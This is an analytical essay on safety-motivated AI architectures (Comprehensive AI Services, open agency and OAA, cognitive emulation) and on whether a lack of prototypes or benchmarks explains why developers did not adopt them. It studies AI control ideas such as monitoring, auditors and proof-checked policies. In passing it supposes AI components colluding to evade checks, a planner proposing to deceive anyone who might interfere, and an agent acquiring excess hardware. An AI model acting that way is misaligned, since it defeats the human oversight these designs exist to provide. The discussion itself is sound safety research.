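# Safety-motivated AI architectures that lacked working prototypes or benchmarks

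## The claim that missing demonstrations held these proposals back

Between 2019 and 2023, several researchers proposed building advanced AI in a different form from the one the industry was settling on, because they expected it to be safer. The best known proposals are Comprehensive AI Services, open agency and cognitive emulation. Leading developers neither describe nor build their systems in any of these ways. Over roughly the same years, another safety idea spread across the industry, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce the kind of output people prefer. Researchers had shown RLHF working on large language models before it spread. One explanation is that developers passed over the three proposals because nobody had given a similar demonstration of them.

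It is a plausible story, but it bundles together several claims that need different kinds of evidence.

### Language models, benchmarks and architectures

The industry settled on the scaled language model, a single large neural network that learns to predict text and improves in a regular way as computing power and data grow. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) grants that developers use a variety of methods, but describes most of them as ways of harnessing the intelligence of one predictor trained on a very large body of data. Pachocki calls this training much simpler than designing a system from scratch, and also less interpretable.

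In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published the best-known evidence that a model's error in predicting unseen text falls as a power law in computing power, data and the number of adjustable values in the network. If C is the computing power and L the error, L is roughly proportional to C^(−α) for some small positive α, so every tenfold increase in C shrinks L by the same fraction. A developer could therefore estimate how much better the next model would predict text before paying to train it.

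A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Its main use is to let people compare systems that were built differently. For example, the research group Epoch AI puts models from rival companies on one index. OpenAI's o3 scored about 147 in April 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153 that November, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored nearly 159 in March 2026.

The conditions of a test matter as much as the tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up on other measures around the time "reasoning" models arrived, but not on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and allows no external tools. Epoch suggests this is because recent training had not focused on such restrictive conditions. A system that passes a job between many components could do badly under rules like these even if its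 design were sound.

An architecture proposal is a plan for what parts an AI system should have and how they should connect. (Researchers also use "architecture" for the internal layout of a single network, which is a different matter.) A training method is a procedure for changing how one model behaves, and RLHF is a training method. The three architecture proposals are these:

- Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) comes from the Oxford researcher Eric Drexler: Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, described general AI as a growing collection of bounded services, each of which performs particular tasks.
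- Open agency keeps planning, choosing, acting and checking as separate roles that people can inspect, and it has a formal version, the Open Agency Architecture (OAA), which David "davidad" Dalrymple published in December 2022 (davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*), and a looser one, which Drexler posted in early 2023.
- Cognitive emulation (CoEm), which the London start-up Conjecture announced in February 2023 in Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation*, would build AI from understandable steps that follow human reasoning and stay near human ability.

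A developer could in principle have adopted both an architecture and a training method. Drexler suggested in a footnote to the open agency essay that RLHF could adapt models to roles inside an open agency. But a company that already has a language model can apply a training method to it and compare the model before and after, whereas adopting an architecture means reorganising the product around new parts, some of which may not exist yet.

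### The four premises

Stated in full, the claim is:

1. None of the three proposals had a working system whose results anyone could set beside a language model's.
2. No developer of leading AI systems adopted any of the three.
3. Developers did adopt safety methods that researchers had shown to work on large models.
4. The difference in demonstration explains the difference in adoption.

Readers were already asking for demonstrations in the comment thread under *Cognitive Emulation*. One objected that a system with many components is not automatically interpretable or robust, and that somebody has to demonstrate such properties for a specific architecture. Another asked whether CoEm could compete with end-to-end deep learning and, if not, how Conjecture expected it to gain traction. The thread shows that forum readers noticed the problem at the time, but not that the lack of demonstrations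 influenced the people who decide what large AI companies build.

Premise 4 is the difficult one, because it could be false even if the first three are true. The comparison covers only three proposals and a handful of methods, so any other difference between the two groups would fit the pattern just as well. One obvious candidate is how easily a method can be added to an existing system. A commenter in the same thread argued that a small organisation produces value through "transferrable or bolt-on components", and that CoEm was not one. Another is the alignment tax, meaning the performance, money or time a developer gives up to make a system safer.

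Neglect of these proposals may also have caused the lack of demonstrations, since demonstrations cost money and funders tend to back whatever already looks promising. Leahy and Alfour (2024) wrote in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* that Conjecture could not afford to develop one component it wanted, a language model that would learn patterns first and facts only afterwards. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the successor to OAA. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explained that the programme had just cancelled its plan for a dedicated machine-learning team because ordinary frontier models would probably soon have many of the needed capabilities. Here fast progress in language models led to the cancellation of planned research, whereas the claim is that missing research let language models dominate the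 field. The decision came in 2025, long after RLHF had spread, so it cannot explain the earlier neglect.

The claim that missing demonstrations explain why developers did not adopt these proposals can be read in three ways. The strongest is that a good demonstration would have been enough to win adoption. A single well-demonstrated safety idea that developers ignored would refute that. Another is that developers adopt nothing without a demonstration, which a single idea they adopted on argument alone would refute. The most modest is that demonstrations would have appreciably raised the odds of adoption. This reading is the easiest to believe but the hardest to test, because individual counterexamples of either kind would not refute it.

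### Prototype, comparable demonstration and adoption

A prototype is a working system, however small, that has the features its proposal says make it safe. By this definition, a product can work without being a prototype, as Conjecture's Tactics shows. Tactics is a platform for writing and running short programs that call language models. Leahy and Alfour's one-line sample program asks a model for a random fluffy mammal. Conjecture markets Tactics as "the foundation of Cognitive Emulation" and promises reliability, oversight and trust, but gives no test results.

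Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) lists what a CoEm system has to avoid: uncapped scaling, autonomous agents or swarms, big black boxes, and goals that come from an optimisation process nobody understands. Tactics lets users switch between language model providers, so the thinking still happens inside big black boxes. Conjecture's litmus test for real CoEms is that they could replace the humans in any scheme without the scheme breaking or behaving very differently. A platform for calling language models does not pass that test merely by running. Leahy and Alfour themselves put Tactics in the first of five phases and CoEm in the fifth, although they add that they have already done a fair amount of work on the fifth. Tactics is a real product and may well make AI workflows easier to review, but it is not a prototype of CoEm.

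MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, falls short for a similar reason. davidad cites it as a system that separates learning a model of the world from planning against that model, much as OAA would, and says it can probably still beat GPT-4 at Go. That is a reasonable point in favour of separation, but OAA's safety case also requires a world-model that people understand, and davidad concedes that MuZero's was not trained for any form of interpretability.

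CAIS also fits the definition poorly. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler 2019), a set of slides for a January 2019 workshop, describes the framework as "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", and a description cannot be prototyped. To the extent that CAIS is a forecast, it should be judged by whether the field developed as Drexler expected. Premise 1 applies only to the part that makes recommendations.

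A demonstration is comparable if the prototype and a language model are tested on the same task, with the same measure and the same budget. The budget has to include human labour as well as computing power. If an engineer approves every plan in one system while the other runs alone, a difference in their scores may be due to the engineer's work.

Adoption means use by developers of leading AI systems in models or products they release. Discussion and citation do not count, a distinction that matters because these ideas circulated widely on AI safety forums. A common design that resembles one of the proposals is harder to classify if its developer arrived at it independently. Current AI products often split work among many agents, which sounds rather like open agency, but they can lack the feature that was supposed to make open agency safe, which is that a person can follow the agents' roles.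 Willison (2026) quotes a review of OpenAI's model Astra 6.2 by the developer Theo Browne, who found that it could bring in many subagents on long tasks, apparently including a reviewer, and manage them pretty well. Two hours into building a video-game level, however, the model stopped and asked which of two cryptically named files the reviewer's clips should go to, and Browne had no way to understand the question.

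Even if the roles had been perfectly legible, it would be better to call the result convergence than adoption if OpenAI had reached the design on its own because delegation gets work done. Premise 4 is about how developers responded to proposals, and a developer that never considered a proposal cannot have rejected it for lack of a demonstration. Convergence is still useful evidence about whether the form is workable, and it would count as a success for the descriptive part of CAIS. The resemblance is weak evidence for open agency, since Drexler wrote at the outset that people often use AI in this pattern already and that the essay's claim was that the pattern scales. A system that includes a very large model can still fit Drexler's scheme, which specifies roles and relationships and allows a model of any size to fill any role.

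### A ladder of evidence

Evidence for an architecture comes in grades, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. A written argument gives reasons to expect that the design would be safe and useful. It may be entirely correct, but readers can check only the reasoning.
2. A specification names the parts, what passes between them and what must be true for the whole to work. davidad's OAA post, which describes itself as an early draft, belongs here: it goes through the components one by one and lists the hypotheses on which the plan depends.
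3. A toy system runs on an artificial problem small enough to understand completely. One commenter on the OAA draft told davidad that, if its central mathematical idea works, there should be a minimal toy example of it working. By the commenter's account davidad agreed, and had this on a list of things to demonstrate.
4. A working system on a real task does something that people wanted done anyway.
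5. A matched comparison gives the architecture and a language model the same task, measure and budget. ARIA once planned something close to this. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, one part of the programme set out to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that would greatly reduce risks relative to a general-purpose chat interface; ARIA has since turned that part towards cybersecurity.
6. A trend that holds as scale grows comes from building the same design at several sizes and finding that the result persists.

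A toy system with the right safety features is a prototype, but a comparable demonstration requires a matched comparison. Premise 1 can therefore be true of a proposal that had an excellent toy system, or even a useful product, but nothing that a developer could compare with the model it was already training.

Language models have had the strongest grade of evidence since Kaplan's curves, and developers still collect measurements of the same kind. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models on one fixed dataset. They found that a standard measure of prediction error had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. Outsiders can use such a series to detect and measure a change of pace. Conjecture complained that such curves reveal nothing about which capabilities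 will emerge, and the complaint has some force, because a lower prediction error does not show that a model is safer.

An architecture proposed for its safety would need two scaling curves, one for how well the system performs and one for whether the safety feature still works. The safety feature could easily become less effective as the system grows. People may be able to follow every plan that a small open agency produces but lose that ability once its planners become much more capable than they are, so a safe and legible toy system is weak evidence about the same design at full size.

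## Comprehensive AI Services

Comprehensive AI Services is the oldest of the three proposals and the hardest to picture as a prototype, because much of it is an argument about how to think about AI. Writers on AI safety in the 2010s often imagined advanced AI as a single agent with its own goals for the world, which would improve itself until it far outstripped people. Drexler argued in his 2019 report that a collection of systems that each do a job and stop could have the same abilities. The text first circulated as a series of documents between December 2016 and November 2018, when translation, image recognition and game playing were mostly done by separate systems. OpenAI's GPT-2, an early large language model, appeared a month after the report.

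### What counts as a service

A service, in Drexler's sense, is a task that an AI system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program. It delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. In translation, the standard example, the system receives a sentence, returns a translation, and is done. The task is bounded, but the system's knowledge need not be. Knowing chemistry helps when translating a chemistry textbook, and Drexler had no objection to a translator with superhuman knowledge of psychology, history and engineering too.

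A service can be an agent in the everyday sense. A self-driving car, for example, perceives, plans and acts, but its task ends when the passenger arrives. Drexler wanted to show that nobody needs an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent, by which he meant a single opaque system that has every ability, modifies itself and pursues open-ended goals in the world.

Most of the argument depends on whether an AI's goals are open-ended. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as surviving, keeping their goals intact, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology and acquiring resources. These could bring an AI into conflict with people whatever its original purpose. Drexler replied that such intermediate goals are useful only if the final goal concerns the future. If the only goal of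 Google's translation system is to translate the current sentence, a second data centre would not help it, however intelligent the system became. Bostrom had also argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Drexler saw this as support for services, since it means a highly intelligent system can have a limited goal.

Drexler also expected ordinary engineering pressure to keep services narrow. Just as a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers, an efficient translation system would not plan vehicle routes, because the extra ability would use resources without any benefit. This holds only if developers try to limit computing power and side effects, and if narrow systems need fewer resources to do a given job, an assumption that language models later undermined.

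### How services would make new services

The report's main mechanism is the automation of AI research and development. If AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can gradually automate AI research, which consists of such tasks. By 2017 researchers had used machine learning to find better network designs and training algorithms, although people still had to define what the search covered.

Suppose a port authority wants software that reads cargo documents in forty languages and selects shipments for inspection. In Drexler's scheme, one service interprets the request and puts questions to the port's staff. A design service proposes several ways to build the software, mostly from existing parts such as a translator and a document reader, and another service builds and trains the candidates. Separate critic services try to make the candidates fail. Another model predicts what people would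 approve of and flags anything objectionable, such as choosing shipments by the sender's nationality. The staff pick a version and install it as fixed software. A monitoring service then collects its mistakes, which the development services use to build and test the next version.

Every step, including building a system, comes to an end, and no part needs a goal as broad as the port's prosperity. The inspection software cannot develop software, and the services that develop it do not run the port. Drexler emphasized this separation of learning from competence. People learn and act with the same brain, but an AI system can act without learning, so the version that passed its tests in March can still be in use, unchanged, in June.

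Development services are software, so other development services can improve them. The result is recursive improvement in which no single system improves itself. Because clients can ask for a new service for any task, the services together can eventually do whatever a general intelligence could. Drexler intended the "comprehensive" in CAIS as the equivalent of the "general" in AGI.

This arrangement also has an economic argument in its favor. If N copies of a service pool their experience, they gather a given amount in about 1/N of the time a single copy would need, and the training cost per copy also falls to 1/N. If developers correct each new kind of error promptly, any particular copy has at most about a 1/N chance of encountering it. Tesla was then producing about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware, so a situation that needed human advice only once would affect one car in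 100,000.

Drexler pointed out that a collection of AI services need not be a single agent, even if each service is an agent. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anything whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, but this does not imply that a group of such systems has a utility function of its own. There is no standard way to combine several agents' utility functions into one, and rational players in a game can easily end up with an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached. A client can also ask one service to criticise another's work, which would be pointless if the two were a single agent.

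This is a good argument that a collection of services need not behave as one agent. A particular collection still might, and Drexler listed the unintended emergence of agent-like behaviour among the risks that needed more study.

### Description, forecast and advice

The report's description of the AI industry in 2019 was largely accurate. Companies offered translation, speech recognition and image recognition as services, and built larger products by combining components. A self-driving car with a voice interface, for example, had separate parts for vision, planning and speech. Anyone could check this against existing products without building anything.

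Drexler's forecasts were riskier. He expected broadly capable systems to consist of distinct components, and thought it implausible that training one undifferentiated system would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving. He also expected highly capable services to arrive before AGI agents, and demand for such agents to be weak because services would already be doing the work.

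Researchers could have tested the forecast about components on a small scale at the time by training one network on ten unrelated tasks and ten smaller networks on one task each, with the same total computing budget. They could then have repeated the comparison at larger sizes. A reader of the report suggested an even simpler test, which was to connect the inner layers of a network that plays Super Mario to those of a network that translates Greek and see whether training uses the connections.

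The engineering advice was the best basis for a prototype. Drexler recommended building systems from stable components that developers test separately, and controlling each component from outside by limiting its size and the information it receives, resetting its memory, and training it on a narrow curriculum. These controls should work even if nobody understands what happens inside the component.

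Drexler suggested monitoring which services a system uses. A system that organises food production has good reason to use services that prepare and deliver food, but a request to synthesise neurotoxins should set off an alarm. Researchers could have tested a prototype by hiding a few malicious jobs among thousands of innocent ones, then counting how many it detected and how many false alarms it raised.

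Drexler's argument about collusion would also have been worth testing. He argued that AI systems that check each other's answers would find it hard to conspire if there were many of them, they differed in knowledge and role, and a single defector could ruin the plot. Researchers could have planted dishonest components in such a group and measured how often the others caught them as the group became larger and more varied.

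Drexler reported no experiments of this kind. His report is a written argument with the beginnings of a specification. It lists the parts of a service-development system and sketches the pipeline, but it does not specify what must pass between the parts or when the system would fail. The published work it cites on automated network design shows that some of the components existed, but not that the architecture is safe. Drexler called the services model "extraordinarily flexible", which is attractive in a framework but makes the model hard to test, because almost any system could be made to fit it.

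### Would integrated systems win?

The main objection, as Ngo (2019) put it in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, is that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo used his own essay as an example. Writing it required an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and reading and kept changing as he wrote. It is hard to see how to divide that work between a service that understands ideas and one that writes essays. Ngo did not object to modules as such, but the best division of labour may be one that no person would think of or could follow, which would put a system restricted to comprehensible parts at a disadvantage. If many services need the same underlying faculties, it is probably more efficient to build those faculties once, in one system that learns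 new tasks quickly.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, published a summary of the 210-page report in January 2019 and raised a similar objection, based on the track record of deep learning. In vision and language, systems trained end to end (from raw input to output) had overtaken systems that people had divided into stages, and robotics seemed to be following the same pattern. Shah expected services to come first, because they need less computing power, and integrated systems to replace them later. Two years later, Shah still held this view, but added that structured systems would handle the hardest tasks at any given time until there was enough data and computing power to do them end to end.

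Drexler replied by email, and Shah posted parts of the exchange with permission. Drexler argued that an integrated agent looks simpler only because its workings are hidden. The agent must contain some mechanism for combining its skills, and a collection of services could use the same mechanism visibly. Drexler also thought most skills have few direct links. Organic synthesis has little to do with ancient Greek, so a system gains little by integrating them tightly.

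Shah suspected that this separateness reflects the limits of human minds more than the structure of the tasks. Drexler had acknowledged in his reply that services could exchange information in learned codes that people cannot read, and that developers could train them jointly. Shah noted that the more closely services are joined, the harder it is to tell what each of them knows, and the safety advantages of keeping them separate start to disappear.

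Shah's side of the argument over whether skills are separate has held up better. Training on text of every kind produced single models that can handle both chemistry and Greek. Only a direct comparison could show whether a modular system with the same resources would have done worse. Another participant in the discussion proposed a compromise in which translation, autocorrection and text classification would all use one language service that learned from the errors of all three. This was fairly close to what the industry was about to build. Shah broadly agreed that it could work but expected it to be opaque.

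### Would agents arise among the services?

Even if services came first, people might assemble them into agents. Ngo imagined a company whose chief executive can no longer improve on one AI's strategic advice or another AI's execution. The company would have no reason to keep the executive, and without one the services would merge into a single system with a goal like maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

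The report gives reasons to expect it less often. Drexler argued that speed matters most in tactical decisions, whereas strategic decisions usually leave people time to compare options, and that senior people like to keep their authority. This seems plausible for a large company's board. It is less reassuring about somebody who wants a machine that makes money unattended, a case Drexler admitted was particularly difficult.

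Ngo also worried about the overseer that would have to choose and combine services for each new job. This work requires a broad understanding of the world and may take as long as the job itself, so the overseer could effectively be an agent. Drexler could reply that the overseer would itself consist of bounded services, but that again raises the question of whether a system divided this way can compete.

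Commenting on Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked about a much cruder design, in which a service that makes plans is connected to a service that carries them out and the pair has internet access. Shah first answered that the combination would lack dangerous intermediate goals because both services are bounded: the planner thinks for an hour, and the executor takes one step at a time. Dai objected that a planner asked to cure cancer could still return a plan that involves deceiving anyone who might interfere. Shah conceded the point, which meant that the dangerous goals would be in the plan instead of the service. Shah still saw this as an improvement because people can read a plan before it is executed, but Dai was imagining a builder in a hurry who had removed that step.

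This exchange is probably the most useful criticism of CAIS. It suggests that bounding each service achieves little unless someone also inspects what the services pass to each other.

In the report, Drexler expects people to build AGI agents unless someone actively prevents it, and he finds no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. He hopes that highly capable services will arrive earlier and help people prepare defences. Dai did not see how there would be time to prepare if connecting a few services was enough to make an agent. Drexler's answer in the report is that AGI agents would require conceptual breakthroughs, but his argument for this is thin, and Shah agreed that it was not strong enough to convince everyone.

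### Drexler's reassessment in 2023

In 2023, Drexler reviewed the report section by section and concluded that, overall, its abstract model of AI development fitted reality quite well, even though language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. His assessments of the individual sections were more mixed.

Some expectations in the report had clearly held up. It had proposed training models on news, fiction, law and advice columns to predict what people would approve of, and language models could now make such predictions. AI was also helping to develop AI, for instance by generating training data and supplying feedback that people would otherwise have given. A concern raised in the report had eased too, because models had acquired broad knowledge of the world from text, with little need to learn by acting in it.

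Drexler conceded other points. The report had envisaged specialised systems for specialised services, but a single technology could now translate, summarise, converse and write code. Drexler granted that this significantly, though not decisively, weakened the argument that an AGI agent would be more complex to build than a set of services. General agents also looked easier to achieve than before, and Drexler still expected developers to build them. Because a language model can imitate almost any character, it could also readily play a hostile agent.

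Drexler nonetheless took the versatility of language models as support for the services view, arguing that a general model is easy to adapt to a focused role. This standard of evidence is rather lenient. If many separate systems would have confirmed the view, and one general system in many roles also confirms it, it is hard to see what could have counted against it.

The change also matters for safety. The translator Drexler described in 2019 was safe partly because it had no other skills. When a user asks a general model to translate, all its other skills remain available, and only its training and instructions keep it on the task. Drexler described the resulting focus as flawed but bounded, which is a much weaker assurance than not having the other skills at all.

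### Do the products of 2025 and 2026 amount to CAIS?

Leading AI products now have some features of CAIS and lack others:

| Feature of CAIS | Leading products in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tasks with an end, done for a client | Present, though a task can now take hours |
| Central training, with tests before release | Present |
| AI that helps with AI research | Present and growing |
| Specialised components with limited skills | Mostly absent, since one general model fills many roles |
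| Limits on what each component knows | Mostly absent |
| Exchanges between components that people can follow | Unreliable |

Drexler's safety argument depended most on the features that are absent. Pachocki describes current methods as mostly ways of harnessing one predictor, which is nearly the opposite of assembling general ability from specialists.

OpenAI's Astra 6.2 and its subagents superficially resemble a small economy of services. But Drexler wanted people to be able to monitor exchanges like the question that baffled Browne during the video-game job. If the subagents are copies of one general model, they also lack the variety that Drexler relied on to prevent collusion, and a copy may well overlook the same mistakes the original makes.

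It is harder to decide whether such a system is still bounded. Building one level of a video game has an end, so it meets the definition of a service. But Drexler never said how long a bounded time could be, and Ngo had warned that "service" was a fuzzy notion that might stop making sense for much more powerful systems. An agent that works for hours and chooses its own steps can meet the definition while doing much of the long-range planning that Drexler hoped to confine.

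Developers now sell general systems to which a customer can hand over a whole job, so the forecast of weak demand for agents has held up poorly if such systems count as agents. It has held up better under the report's narrower definition, because a product like Astra 6.2, which was doing a job for Browne, is quite different from a self-modifying system with open-ended goals of its own.

Drexler's more recent essays keep the core of the 2019 view and find a place in it for general models. In June 2025, Drexler published an essay on specialisation in the online newsletter *AI Prospects*, with a subtitle stating that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role." Another essay there, *The Resource Frame*, treats AI as a pool of capabilities that people can shape, combine and direct. It traces the fear of capable AI to features that evolution gave biological intelligence, continuing the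 2019 report's objection to modelling AI on human minds. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide by a long-standing reader, calls the rejection of anthropomorphism a cornerstone of Drexler's thinking.

Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which was online by January 2026, gives the clearest statement of his current position and looks back over two years and twenty-seven articles. It argues that people can steer superintelligent-level capabilities through structured workflows, without autonomous agents that pursue their own agendas. In 2019 Drexler had argued that developers would have little practical reason to build AGI agents, even if some built them anyway. The newer claim is about what people could do if they chose to, so sales of agents cannot refute it. This makes a demonstration more valuable, since building such a workflow is the natural way to show that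 it is possible.

"Stalled" is therefore a poor word for CAIS as a whole. A description cannot stall, and the forecasts have turned out partly right (AI-assisted research) and partly wrong (specialised components). The word comes closest to fitting the engineering advice, but it still suggests a project that started and then stopped, and Drexler's report set out no system to build. A demonstration might have led people to take that advice seriously in 2019 or 2020. After that, it would also have had to overcome the growing evidence that one general model could do the work of many specialists.

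## Open agency

Drexler's next proposal dropped the assumption that each component would have narrow skills, which language models had undermined. An open agency can consist entirely of broadly capable models. Its safety depends instead on keeping their roles separate and on people being able to inspect what passes between them.

Two designs share the name "open agency". Drexler's open agency model organises AI systems and people much as a company organises its staff, and anyone could have built a small version with the language models of early 2023. davidad's Open Agency Architecture (OAA) relies on mathematical proof, and several of its main parts did not exist yet. davidad published first, but Kolly and Segerie (2023) explain in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* that he took the name and many of the high-level ideas from Drexler. Their account is based on discussions with davidad, who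 also proofread it.

### Drexler's model: planning a factory

In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler proposed an alternative to a single agent that makes plans nobody else can see and carries them out itself. He granted that such an agent may suit a narrow task like driving. He intended the open agency for work that needs many skills over a long period, such as building a factory.

Suppose a company wants a battery factory. Its managers write a prompt that states the goal, site, budget, opening date and pollution limits. Several generative models each return several plans, most of which the company will discard. As with a bounded service, each model's task ends when it returns its plans.

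Other models then critique the plans. One might estimate costs while another looks for fire hazards or unexplained steps. Drexler considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection. The managers compare the remaining plans and choose one.

Separate agents carry out the plan in small pieces, each with a budget and a schedule. If the plan is to build a battery factory, one agent negotiates the steel contracts and another programs the assembly robots. Auditors that took no part in planning or building compare spending and progress with the plan, and the managers use the auditors' findings to revise it. If the purchasing agent orders far more computing hardware than the factory needs, an auditor should notice before the next instalment is paid.

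The design separates roles, and very large models could fill all of them, so Drexler warns readers against taking it for a team of specialists. Companies similarly separate the person who approves payments from the person who makes them. Both may be accountants with the same training, but the separation still prevents some thefts. Likewise, a planner that knows everything about factories cannot build one if it can only submit a document. Drexler hopes that imperfectly aligned models will do less damage in this arrangement, because a bad plan has to get past several other models.

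That hope depends on people being able to read the plans. A plan must make sense to the components that carry it out, but Drexler says only that people may be able to interpret it too, "with caveats". For example, a purchasing agent can process a million-line parts list that no manager could review. The scheme depends more on the critics' independence as they do more of the reviewing.

One reader asked what the model offered beyond giving an organisation AI tools, which companies were already doing. The same reader worried that well-behaved parts could still go wrong as a whole, for instance if every part faced pressure to obtain a larger budget. Another reader guessed that the extra checking would require 10 to 20 times as much hardware to run the system, but thought this worthwhile for users who would be liable for any harm.

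Drexler's essay reports no experiments, so it ranks as a written argument on the ladder of evidence. Unlike davidad's proposal, however, his could have been prototyped with existing technology. A toy version would have needed only a few prompts, some test plans with deliberate flaws, and a count of the flaws that went undetected.

### davidad's architecture: a proof before acting

davidad had a much more ambitious task in mind than a factory. He wanted an AI system that could end what he called the acute risk period, the time during which somebody might build a catastrophic AI, without being a catastrophe itself. For stakes like these he did not want to rely on critics' opinions. People would describe the world and their limits in a formal language, AI would search for a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation), and a machine would check a proof that the policy stays within the limits.

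The formal description of the world comes first. AI "modellers" would help people write it, from quantum chemistry upwards, and people would have to understand all of it as well as they understand existing science. Since any one model is bound to be wrong somewhere, davidad proposed using a whole set of probability distributions, an approach related to a theory called infra-Bayesianism. If S is the set and π a policy, the guarantee is the lowest probability of staying safe under any distribution P in the set:

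guaranteed safety of π = minimum over P in S of P(safe | π)

For example, if three acceptable flood models put the chance that a dam fails under some policy at 0.1%, 0.5% and 2%, the system can guarantee only a 98% chance that the dam will hold. Choosing the set of models is difficult because a set that is too small may not include an accurate model, which would make the guarantee worthless. A set that is too large will include some model in which every policy has a bad outcome, so no policy will pass.

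Much of what this step needs was missing in 2022. Kolly and Segerie point to the lack of earlier work on computing with infra-Bayesian models and of a common language in which theories of different kinds and scales could fit together. They thought researchers should tackle both problems before going far with the rest of the plan. davidad expected the world model to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. A commenter with years of experience in quantum chemistry found this hard to believe, since simulating a cube one nanometre wide can take days on hundreds of processor cores. Another commenter replied that the model would be a coarse projection of the world, not a full simulation. A coarse model needs less computation, but it still has to include whatever a clever policy might exploit.

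The next step is to state what the AI must not do. davidad wanted a list of measurable features of possible futures, such that keeping all of them near zero would make an existential catastrophe unlikely. He thought people could do this without writing down everything they value, just as keeping sound below 80 decibels protects your hearing even if you know nothing about music. One candidate was a rule against crossing boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and the outside world. This rule would cover violence and pandemics but would not make the AI cure cancer, which develops inside the boundary. Researchers had started to formalise boundaries, but nobody had a definition that worked across a large world model. Nobody had the AI "elicitors" meant to help people express their wishes in the model's language either. Kolly and Segerie doubted that a partial list of limits would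 remain safe for decades, though it might be good enough for a few weeks.

Reinforcement learning would then search for policies that do well inside the world model. A verified simulator would look for ways each policy could go wrong, and a bargaining program would choose among the policies according to the preferences of the people affected, who would vote on whether to deploy the result. The reward would turn negative after a set date, giving the policy an incentive to stop. Kolly and Segerie call this a shutdown timer, as opposed to a shutdown button. No simulator existed that was both broad enough to matter and fast enough to train on. Learning methods were also a problem. According to the discussion under their post, even MuZero could not handle the board game Stratego effectively.

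In the final check, a very capable and entirely untrusted AI can search for a proof, because a small trusted program verifies the proof separately and rejects any mistake. davidad says the AI's cleverness can affect how long the check takes but not whether it is correct.

One kind of proof assigns every state of a system a danger score that is never negative and is at least 1 in any harmful state. If the checker confirms that the score never rises on average from one step to the next, the chance of ever reaching a harmful state is no greater than the starting score. A system that starts at 0.01 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching a harmful state, provided the model describes the world accurately. Such checks were hard to scale in 2022. According to Kolly and Segerie, the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and about a million in 2022, but checks on systems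 trained by reinforcement learning still worked only in simple environments.

davidad argued that if any of his hypotheses failed, people would find out before deployment and the project would be a flop instead of a disaster. This is convincing for the proof, since a policy without one simply does not run. It is less convincing for the world model, because a proof can be perfectly valid about a model that leaves out the thing that kills you. davidad had once made this criticism of similar ideas himself, but had come to think that good enough models were plausible.

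### Does dividing the system lose the intelligence?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, stated the main objection in July 2022, before either open agency post appeared. He was writing about AI services, and he presented Drexler's case through an "Imaginary Eric", admitting that he might be misrepresenting him. Soares expected that if a system were split into services, either the services would fail to capture "the heart of intelligence" and be too weak to matter, or one of them would contain enough general intelligence to pose the whole alignment problem by itself.

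In the factory example, a planner that can only rearrange existing layouts is easy to trust but adds little. To invent a new battery chemistry and a way to manufacture it, a planner must reason about how materials, suppliers and regulators will respond to its proposals. Someone then has to verify that planner's goals, however many auditors review its plans afterwards. Soares thought this would become hardest when an AI's abilities suddenly start to extend far beyond its training but its good behaviour does not.

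Drexler's side replied, in the comments under davidad's post, that the objection confuses the services model with a separate argument that AI systems would find it hard to collude, and that this argument does not require any of them to have limited intelligence. Drexler likewise writes in his essay that dividing labour does not mean dividing competence.

An open agency need not be weak, because its planner can be as intelligent as you like. One part may even contain a full general intelligence, which the other parts must keep in check. davidad found Drexler's argument that collusion can be prevented convincing for large, carefully designed groups, but he thought collusion would become almost certain with only two superintelligent systems arguing against each other. If he is right, a cheap prototype with one planner and one critic would provide little evidence about the design he and Drexler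 had in mind.

davidad's own reply is more direct. He agreed that one part of OAA would have "enough AGI", and said which one: the part that searches for policies. The formal specification would aim it and the model checker would reject anything that missed. He also did not mind the charge, which Soares had made against Drexler, of going around the central problem, if that problem is to build a system to which humanity could happily defer forever. OAA was a compromise for a world with little time left.

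A commenter answered that the central problem is the more modest one of building something that acquires a great deal of understanding that people lack and uses it to do something impressive without killing them. davidad replied that the world model would mostly consolidate known science, and that superhuman ingenuity would go into the engineering, where the checker could catch it. His answer to Soares therefore depends on the quality of the world model. Another reader pointed out that a system able to find such policies would also be very good at finding gaps in the theorem.

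Soares also argued that an undivided system might become dangerous before the people with the divided one had achieved anything, which neither reply addresses. Kolly and Segerie quote him as doubtful about davidad's technical hopes for OAA but impressed that the plan might be feasible if those hopes worked out.

### The prototype roadmap and the Gaia Network

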